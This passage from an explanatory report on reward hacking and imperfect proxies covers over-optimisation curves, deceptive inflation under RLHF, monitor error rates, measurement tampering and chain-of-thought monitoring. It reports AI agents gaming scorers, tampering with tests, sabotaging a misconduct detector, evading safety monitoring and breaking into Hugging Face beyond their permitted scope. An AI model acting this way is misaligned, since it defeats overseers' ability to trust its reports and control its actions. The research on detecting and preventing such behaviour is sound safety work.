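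Length can also mislead within the familiar range. If informative answers tend to be longer, length predicts quality, but padding an answer makes it longer without adding information. The clicks that only reflected users' free time failed as a surrogate for the same reason. An experiment that changes only the length would reveal the mistake here too.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how these failures build up during optimisation. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the *gold* model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and used the gold model to measure how the "true"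 score changed.

They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases they expressed the distance from the starting model as d = √KL. For best-of-n,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The gold score rose and then fell, and these curves fit it well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

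The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The gain peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning.

With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or choosing from about 150 responses. The gain is a quarter smaller when choosing from 22,000 responses, and it disappears at 24 million. The proxy score rises throughout, so someone watching only that score would miss the decline.

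Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reward models stayed more reliable under optimisation when they were larger or trained on more data, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Increasing the size of the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from optimisation but hardly changed the point at which the gold score peaked. Because normally distributed noise alone can't make the gold score fall, they attributed the decline mainly to responses unlike those the reward model had learned from.

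In the experiment, the gold model was the truth by definition, so the curves don't include error from any gap between what people choose when they compare responses and what they actually want.

Later work found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the true score. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a parabola in KL, but only about as well as a parabola in d, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data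 without finding a clear law for its effect.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined a proxy as *unhackable* if no change of action rule can raise the proxy's expected value while lowering the expected outcome. The following invented example shows how strict this definition is.

| Check on each patch | Outcome | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
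| C | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the three checks correctly. But if an agent switches from always using B to tossing a coin between A and C, its average proxy score rises from 1 to 1.5 while its average outcome falls from 2 to 1.5.

The theorem mainly assumes that the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely and that the proxy and the outcome each vary across rules. Under these assumptions, an unhackable proxy must rank all rules exactly as the outcome does. The expected proxy and the expected outcome are both weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so unless the two sets of weights point in the same direction, some small change in those frequencies raises the expected proxy and lowers the expected outcome.

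If we drop the first premise and the agent must choose one check and stick to it, the proxy in the table is safe. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of rules with some real difference between them, a safe proxy exists that isn't equivalent to the outcome. The definition of hackability also covers every possible switch, including ones that training would never make. Fully optimising the proxy in the table leads to A, which is also best for the outcome, so a hackable proxy isn't necessarily harmful.

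In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled a proxy that omits at least one of several features of the world that people value. They assumed that people always prefer more of each feature and that the features compete for limited resources. Under these assumptions, an agent that keeps increasing the proxy will drive the omitted features down to their minimum.

Suppose a project has 100 hours a week to divide between speed and security, and the value to users is ln(speed hours) + ln(security hours). The proxy counts only speed. At first the project spends 20 hours on each and wastes the other 60.

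| Hours on speed | Hours on security | Value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 5.99 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The agent first uses the idle hours, which helps everyone. When those run out, it takes hours from security, and the value falls without limit. The loss is unlimited only if the last few hours of security are worth more and more as they disappear. Guaranteeing a minimum level of security would limit the loss. With 20 hours reserved for security, the value would end at 7.38, not far below the 7.82 from an even split.

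### Agents that aim at the measure

Gao and colleagues believed their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described similar behaviour in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), where leading models exploited faults in its scoring instead of solving the tasks. When METR asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them, so ignorance of what users wanted doesn't explain the behaviour.

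Telling a model not to cheat may not reduce reward hacking much. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) includes a comparison of prompts in which the original wording led to reward hacking in 80 per cent of attempts. The rate was still 80 per cent with "Please do not cheat" added, 70 per cent with a request not to reward hack, and 95 per cent with a request to use only methods the designer likely intended.

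The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a study Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat. Without being trained to, it also began to pretend to share its trainers' aims, consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined criminals, and when asked to help with code for the study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misconduct.

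Further training on human preferences fixed only part of the problem. According to the abstract quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. A developer who tested only chat behaviour would have concluded that the problem was gone.

Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic followed this up in August 2026 by studying a more realistic source of bad behaviour. They trained a version of Claude on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew or judged to be open to reward hacking. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*, the model attacked internal and third-party systems in simulations, altered its own reward function and tried to get around safety monitoring. It hadn't shown comparable behaviour before this training.

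The misconduct spread less widely than in the 2025 study. Astral Codex Ten reports that Qi's model was no worse than the ordinary one on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers said it would be graded and let it see the grader.

One possible explanation, from the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, is that reflexes such as an irritating writing style carry over to ordinary use, but elaborate plans to win a grade appear only where there is a grade to win. John Schulman, who worked on the 2022 curves, suggested that models treat people more like graders with a loose rubric, whom a model can flatter but not hack. Neither explanation is settled, and comparing the two Anthropic studies can't settle the question because they used different models and training environments.

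Broken tasks are especially harmful in training. If a task is impossible, only cheating can earn a reward. Suppose an agent trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at such a task, and one of them cheats successfully. That attempt gets a credit of +2.65 and each of the seven honest attempts gets −0.38, so training reinforces cheating and discourages honest work.

Impossible tasks also contributed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that OpenAI had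 unintentionally made impossible.

The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score. Stealing answer keys was a lesser motive, since many were already confident that their own task had no solution. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They spent some of their effort trying to pass, by deception, a check that they only believed the scorer would make. An agent can therefore optimise for its own guess about what is measured, which may be something the designer never considered.

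*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models exploited natural shortcuts in tasks that required a series of tool operations. The rate ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In a comparison that the security company Gray Swan (2026) published in December, five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had the lowest rates, between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent. The rates depend heavily on how tempting a test's shortcuts are, so figures from the two benchmarks can't be compared with each other.

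### What the remedies achieve

Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty to limit optimisation. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

Another way to limit optimisation of the proxy is to pick at random from the best-scoring tenth of ordinary responses instead of taking the top one. Jessica Taylor proposed this method, called *quantilisation*, in 2016. It can make any kind of bad response at most ten times as common as it is among ordinary responses. With the rare huge errors in the earlier table, it would pick a wrongly scored patch 1 per cent of the time, and the average merit would be about 1.7, compared with 0.0 for taking the best-scoring of 10,000.

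**Combining reward models.** Averaging the scores of five reward models raises the real share of the gain from 50 to 83 per cent if their errors are independent and each model's error has the same variance as the merit. But models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. If half of each model's error variance is common to all five, the real share is 63 per cent, and adding more such models cannot raise it above 67 per cent.

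Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that combining several reward models cautiously, for example by using the lowest of their scores, practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling and improved performance by up to 70 per cent. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that combining reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models sometimes all made the same error.

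**Refreshing the proxy.** Developers can collect new judgements during training and fit a new reward model to the responses the agent now produces. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of covering the same total distance d in k rounds, each with a fresh reward model:

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

At the distance where a single round peaks, the gold score is βd. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add βd × ln 4, making the score 2.4 times as high. This figure is predicted, not measured, and it assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The prediction must fail once the rounds get short enough. Refreshing the proxy also doesn't reduce the loss from ordinary noise, which is part of α.

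*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from flawed environments but describes the boundary as fuzzy. If the agent scores well within the rules without doing what the designer intended, the designer usually has to change the reward. If it exploits a bug to avoid the challenge, the designer has to fix the bug.

Training environments can contain many faults. ITmedia reports that Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training in February 2026 after finding signs of reward hacking. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month to review them, and found reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10 per cent of them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited their environments before training began but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

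None of these figures measures how much the repairs reduced hacking. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misconduct as severe as that in its recent security incidents.

In the 2025 study, Anthropic also tested inoculation prompts, which told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. Particle News reports that this cut misconduct elsewhere by roughly 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still hacked more than 99 per cent of the time. Prompts that strictly forbade hacking made the wider misconduct worse. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage. The method limits the side effects of a bad proxy but does not make the agent better at the intended task.

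The timing or form of the permission seems to matter. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers tried to get the same benefit by first training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this didn't protect the model from the wider misconduct. Teaching good values beforehand has limits too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training versions of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to have a particular character, then rewarding them for hacking programming tasks. The character training didn't prevent the hacking.

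### Using an imperfect proxy in moderation

The over-optimisation curves also support using imperfect proxies, because the outcome improves before it gets worse. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of ten responses gives 83 per cent of the largest possible gain. Getting the other 17 per cent requires about 15 times as many responses, and optimising beyond that makes the outcome worse.

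The argument for moderation holds only if the first bit of optimisation helps, which isn't always true. The drugs in the CAST trial suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths, so a doctor who prescribed them sparingly would still have caused deaths, only fewer of them. The effect of moderation also changes once an agent can find a hack. Before then, training a little less slightly reduces performance, but afterwards even a short period of training may reward the hack often enough to establish it.

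Deciding when to stop optimising requires some evidence about the outcome, because the proxy keeps rising after the outcome has peaked. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold model. The date library's maintainers could train the agent on tests, save copies at intervals, let each copy handle a few hundred patches, and record the failures users encounter. The comparison would take at least six months, but it would show which copy to keep.

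## What if nobody can see the real outcome?

Counting the failures that each saved copy of an agent causes works only if somebody notices them. A user of the date library who misses an appointment and blames her calendar never files a report, and the owner of the mail filter doesn't see what it deleted. When failures go unnoticed, developers usually rely on people's judgement of the agent's work or on a monitor, and both may reflect only part of what happened.

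### Raters who read only the log

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a common way to train a model on people's judgements. Raters compare pairs of attempts, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent learns to score well on the reward model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where raters see less than the agent does. In its model, a rater reads a log of each attempt, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the attempt with the higher expected return under that belief. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns the return that each attempt appears to have, and the agent learns to maximise that apparent return.

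Suppose the library's agent can convert an old time-zone file to a new format. The conversion succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 6 points. A failure that appears in the log is worth −2, because a maintainer repairs the file the same day. If the agent suppresses error messages, a failure leaves an empty log and is worth −4, because the file stays broken. An empty log could also mean the agent skipped the conversion, which is worth 0. The rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an empty log came from a failure, so she values it at −0.4.

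| What the agent does | True average return | Average return as it appears to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Convert, with errors shown | (6 − 2)/2 = 2 | 2 |
| Convert, with errors suppressed | (6 − 4)/2 = 1 | (6 − 0.4)/2 = 2.8 |
| Skip the conversion | 0 | −0.4 |

The agent learns to suppress the errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the agent's work looks better because the rater overestimates it more. In this example, the agent would lose the incentive only if the rater believed that at least half of all empty logs hide a failure.

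A suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose the agent can run a check that prints nothing when it succeeds, or one that prints a long report. The quiet check is worth 3 points and the other is worth 2, because somebody has to read the report. If the rater thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that an empty log means a quiet check, and otherwise assumes the agent did nothing, which is worth 0, she values the empty log at 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. That is less than 2, so the agent learns to print the long report. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*: the agent gives up some of the true return so that the rater won't underestimate its work. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

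They also proved that whenever the rule that looks best to the raters differs from the truly best rule, it must show at least one of these two faults. (The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that neither rule is best by both standards.) For any rule,

apparent return − true return = average overestimate − average underestimate

The rule that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best rule, so the gap between its apparent and true return is larger. That gap equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so either the overestimate is higher (deceptive inflation), the underestimate is lower (overjustification), or both.

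If the rater knew exactly what rule the agent followed and reasoned perfectly, the apparent and true returns would agree on average. But the rule keeps changing during training, so a level of suspicion that was right for an earlier rule may be wrong for the current one.

### Correcting for what the raters missed

If the developers know what the raters believe, they can sometimes correct the error. In the quiet-check example, suppose they know that the rater puts the chance of a quiet check at 40 per cent and that skipping is worth 0. They can then divide the apparent 1.2 points by 0.4 to recover the true value of 3.

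The correction fails when two different events always produce the same log. A successful conversion leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the rater's comparisons can determine only an average value for the two cases. A learner could assign a very high value to success with errors suppressed and a low value to success with errors shown without contradicting any of the rater's choices. It might then suppress errors even though the developers had modelled the rater correctly.

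Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulated cases where standard training learned the wrong rule. The correction found the best rule in three of them, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because the feedback still left the answer ambiguous. Real raters would be harder to model, since their beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about the entire state of a computer.

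Developers can also have some attempts fully inspected. If a maintainer inspects the file itself after a random share c of the conversions, any hidden failure among them gets its true value of −4. In the example, this removes the incentive to suppress errors only if c is above 44 per cent. An extra penalty of 30 points for every hidden failure the maintainer finds would reduce the necessary share to about 5 per cent. This works only if the inspection reveals the outcome, and no inspection this week would reveal the clock fault.

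### Do people approve more wrong answers after training?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks of 250 questions each. In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. In the second task, a similar-sized model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

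The researchers trained the first model separately with two reward models, one built from people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other from judgements of arguments about such passages. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study showed that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. The table gives evaluators' results before and after training.

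| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct. The trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard. When the researchers trained a model on true correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often.

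Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the passage task weren't given the passage, so they couldn't score answers for correctness. The model in training was given only a short opening section. The critics used GPT-4o to check these shortened passages, and it classified about 86 to 88 per cent as not containing enough information to settle the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing answers.

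The critics repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas the original experiment had shown no gain. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, it learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Most of the gain therefore came from the full passages, but the change of model also mattered.

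Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun the training. The original study's first author told them that the reward models' limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. But those judges had other help that the reward models lacked.

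Given the dispute, the experiment is better read as evidence about an extreme case of Lang's partly informed rater, a reward model that never sees the passage. Training on that model's scores did produce answers that misled people, but the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers try to give the reward model the information it needs to judge answers.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users so much that it became unreliable. The paper also cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

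### Judging after the consequences

Even a careful rater can judge advice badly if she has to predict its results. A customer who is told that a television has every feature she wants will rate the adviser highly, but she only finds out whether it was true when she turns the television on. A rating given at the end of the conversation depends on what she expects, which the adviser can influence.

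*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed collecting the rating after a simulated consequence. A language model plays the customer and decides what to buy, a simulator works out whether the product meets the customer's needs, and the customer then rates the advice. The agent trains on that rating. This method is meant to remove the need for an overseer's foresight, which MONA relied on.

The researchers built a simulated shop where a chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could learn about them only by asking. They scored each purchase by its true value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim features that the products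 didn't have. Its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average true value fell to −0.71. Training on ratings collected after the simulated purchase gave a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher average true value, 0.18.

They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online, in ten shopping scenarios. The participants rated the advice before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

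| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have found no important difference between the chatbots. Human participants evaluated the finished chatbots, but language models supplied the training ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people do all the rating.

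### When the simulator is wrong

An imperfect simulator can still help. Liang and colleagues repeated one experiment using the small chatbot's own model as the simulator instead of one ten times larger. The true value fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

The simulator's errors matter most when the agent can influence them. Suppose honest advice always leads to a suitable purchase and a lie always leads to an unsuitable one, and the simulator gets the result wrong 20 per cent of the time, whatever the chatbot has told the customer. Honest advice then appears to succeed 80 per cent of the time and lies 20 per cent, so honesty still gets more reward. But if the simulator reads the conversation and treats the chatbot's claims as true, every lie appears to succeed. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the conversation out of the simulator's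 prompt. In the loan experiment with MONA, the agent could influence the judgement because a frozen copy of the model judged each application from the agent's own summary.

Even when a simulator is independent of the conversation, it can overrate some actions, and the agent can learn to take them without persuading anybody. If the date library's simulator leaves out clock changes, a patch with the clock fault will look harmless however many simulations are run. In the shop, the consequence is unusually easy to simulate because a list of product features determines whether a purchase was suitable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture longer chains of cause and effect.

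How long the simulation runs also matters. If each week counts for 0.9 times as much as the week before, the weeks after week N carry a share of 0.9^(N+1) of the total weight, counting from week 0. A simulation that stops after week 2 misses up to 73 per cent of what counts, and one that stops after week 26 misses up to 6 per cent. If the discount is too steep, even the 6 per cent figure understates the possible loss, because a patch that fails in week 30 harms the user just as much as one that fails earlier.

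### What a monitor's flag means

A monitor can examine many more attempts than a person has time to read, but it looks for signs of success or misconduct rather than the outcome itself. As the clock patches showed, the outcome can be bad even when the agent follows every rule.

Even for the misconduct it was built to detect, a monitor's flags can be mostly wrong. Suppose 1 per cent of attempts are bad. The monitor flags 90 per cent of the bad ones and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the good ones. In 10,000 attempts, we would expect:

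| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad attempts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good attempts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All attempts | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, or about 15 per cent. Good attempts are so much more common than bad ones that the small share wrongly flagged outnumbers the bad attempts caught. Of the 9,415 attempts that pass, 10 are bad, or about 0.1 per cent. The monitor is therefore much better at making the passed attempts safer than at proving that a flagged attempt was bad.

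These figures depend heavily on how common bad attempts are. With the same error rates:

| Bad attempts overall | Flags that are correct | Bad attempts among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |

When 1 per cent of attempts are bad, half of the monitor's flags would be correct only if it flagged no more than about 0.9 per cent of good attempts. A second check with the same error rates could also help. If the maintainers acted only on attempts that both checks flagged, and the checks' errors were independent, 77 per cent of the double flags would be correct, but the maintainers would miss 19 of the 100 bad attempts instead of 10. The second check would help much less if both tended to mistake the same innocent behaviour for misconduct.

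People with plenty of time don't necessarily do better than this. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors spent 90 minutes on each record of an AI system's research, then estimated the chance that it contained sabotage. The median estimate was 54 per cent for sabotaged records and 40 per cent for harmless ones. In random pairs of audits, one of a sabotaged record and one of a harmless record, the sabotaged record had the higher estimate only 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

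Auditors who flagged every record they rated at 54 per cent or more would catch 51 per cent of the sabotage and wrongly flag 31 per cent of the harmless records. Lowering the threshold to 30 per cent would catch 82 per cent of the sabotage but wrongly flag 73 per cent of the harmless records. If 1 per cent of real records contained sabotage, only about 1.6 per cent of those flagged at the 54 per cent threshold would contain it, compared with 1 per cent of a random selection. This assumes that auditors would have the same error rates outside the experiment.

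### After training on the monitor's verdict

The error rates in such a table apply only to the agent they were measured on. They no longer apply once that agent has learned from the monitor, because training removes the behaviour the monitor flags and leaves the behaviour it misses.

Suppose the developers penalise every flag until the flags disappear. The ten bad attempts that the monitor missed remain. What happens to the 90 it caught depends on what the agent learns. False alarms also disappear, because the agent avoids whatever triggered them.

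| What the agent learns in place of the 90 flagged bad attempts | Flags after training | Bad attempts in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 good attempts | 0 | 10 |
| 60 good attempts and 30 bad ones that pass | 0 | 40 |
| 90 bad attempts that pass | 0 | 100 |

The monitor gives the same result in all three cases. Before training, an attempt that passed had a 0.1 per cent chance of being bad. Now the chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and using the monitor more cannot narrow that range. In the middle case, training reduced bad attempts from 100 to 40, but the monitor now catches none of those 40. Anybody who still assumed that it caught 90 per cent would conclude that there were almost no bad attempts left.

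### Is the outcome good, or do the measurements only look good?

Adding measurements may not help if the agent can affect all of them. *Measurement tampering* means interfering with several measurements so that they all indicate success when the outcome is bad. For example, a programming agent might change the tests so that they pass no matter what the program does. The agent may represent in its network that it changed the tests, even though nobody can tell from the test results.

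In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of extracting such knowledge and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is a diamond in a vault with sensors. Suppose a model can predict what the sensors will show, and its developers want to train it to report whether the diamond is still there. The developers can supply correct answers only for cases they understand.

| | Diamond there? | Sensors indicate a diamond? | Can people label the case reliably? |
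|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A simple theft | No | No | Yes |
| A theft with tampering | No | Yes | No |

The model could fit all the reliable labels by reporting either whether the diamond is there or whether the sensors indicate that it is. These answers differ only in the third row, for which the developers have no labels, so more examples of the first two kinds don't resolve the ambiguity. An extra camera makes tampering harder, but the ambiguity remains for any theft that also fools the camera.

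Which answer the model learns depends on which is easier to learn, because the labels alone don't determine it. If locating the diamond takes less computation than predicting what every sensor will show, ordinary training may happen to give the right answer. The developers would still have no labelled case of tampering to check it against.

### Testing detectors of tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets to test whether a detector could tell real success from measurements that wrongly indicate it. Each dataset has a *trusted* part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an *untrusted* part, where some are wrong. The detector gets the measurements but not the truth. The researchers, who know the truth, pair a case where everything is fine with one where all the measurements wrongly indicate success,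 and check how often the detector gives the first case the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time.

In the diamond dataset, short programs act on a simulated vault. Three measurements record the highest shine in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". A program can steal the diamond, leave an equally hard rock, and alter the functions that report the shine and the description, so that all three measurements look normal. A second dataset consists of stories about an AI system that has a profit target and sometimes plans to deceive an auditor instead of earning the money. A third, highly artificial dataset concerns properties of edited texts.

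The fourth dataset is the closest to everyday programming and contains functions that pass all their tests but may still be wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first would pass if the only tests were 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

The most successful detectors use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. One probe learns to distinguish cases where the measurements disagree from trusted cases. For example, if the object in the vault appears hard enough but not shiny enough, somebody may have tried to tamper with the measurements and failed. The probe then checks for the same activation patterns in cases where every measurement indicates success.

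This probe did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect, and it clearly beat simple methods on the edited texts. On the diamond dataset, four methods beat the simple ones. Roger and colleagues say in one place that the best of these came close to a detector trained on the true answers, and in another that it came nowhere near. On the programming dataset, no method closed much of the gap, and the probes did worse than simple training on the measurements.

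The weakest results therefore came from the most realistic dataset. This may be partly because the test results were hard for the models to predict. The programming dataset also lacks failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence, which is what the most successful probe looks for. The researchers constructed the mismatches themselves instead of training an agent to tamper, and an agent that learned to tamper might leave different signs.

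A later test suggests that this last difference matters. Wen and colleagues tried a probe on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a certain trigger. The probe worked well. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier reported a score of 99.3 per cent on that model for a similar probe, using the same kind of comparison. But Wen's probe did little better than guessing on the model that had come to mislead evaluators through RLHF.

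One possible explanation is that the second model had no internal representation of the errors in its programs, as may happen with small models. A probe can recover only what a model represents. Eliciting latent knowledge could reveal an agent's tampering with the library's tests, but it wouldn't reveal a clock fault that the agent had also failed to detect. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described the general problem as unsolved.

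### Training signal or independent check?

Developers whose monitor currently works can train the agent on the monitor's verdicts, or keep those verdicts out of training and use them to find out what the agent does.

Training on the monitor's verdicts can prevent harm. If the agent replaces most of the flagged behaviour with honest work, as in the middle case above, users are better off. Developers may also have nothing better to train on, since the outcome is hidden. And if a monitor records bad behaviour but nobody acts on it, an agent that is rewarded for that behaviour will keep learning it.

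If developers train a model against a monitor, they lose their means of checking whether training worked. A monitor kept out of training can still detect a problem that the training signal missed. When it flags an attempt, the developers can look for the cause, such as a task that can only be solved by cheating, and fix it. If they instead penalise the flagged attempts and continue training, the monitor becomes part of the training signal.

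One compromise is to use one monitor for training and another for checking. But monitors built from the same language model tend to make the same mistakes, as do reward models trained on similar data.

The second monitor also becomes less independent whenever the developers use it to decide which version of the agent to keep. Choosing the best of eight saved copies uses at most three bits of information from the monitor's verdicts, while rewarding the agent for a pass in each of a million attempts can use up to a million bits. Occasional selection therefore favors versions that the monitor wrongly passes much less strongly than training does. But a developer who keeps retraining and retesting the agent until the monitor raises no alarm will eventually find such a version.

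The choice is especially important for monitors that read a model's written reasoning, because training against such a monitor can make the reasoning less informative. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that some of the language models that grade its agents during training had accidentally been shown the agents' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined OpenAI's evidence that the mistake hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. The accident shows that keeping a check independent takes continuing work, because a developer can accidentally let in information it meant to keep out of training.

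Keeping the monitor out of training doesn't guarantee it will stay useful. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (September 2026) reported that, according to AI safety researchers, OpenAI's Astra model appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. If so, a monitor would have less to read. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI has published datasets and code for measuring how well a monitor can detect behaviour from a model's reasoning, so developers can track changes from one model to the next.

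OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes monitoring a model's reasoning as one of several layers of protection, alongside safety training, behavioural tests and code review by other agents. For the date library, these layers would have to include a check that can detect a one-hour error in April.

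## Is there a general test of success that works across tasks?

A simulated clock change would have exposed the fault in the date library, but it wouldn't help a hospital judge a new drug. Every useful check so far has depended on knowing something about the task. With a test that worked for all tasks, developers wouldn't have to foresee each fault. Researchers have looked for such a test by asking whether a single quantity can express every goal, whether a single guarantee can cover every learner, and whether a single observable sign can show success before the outcome arrives.

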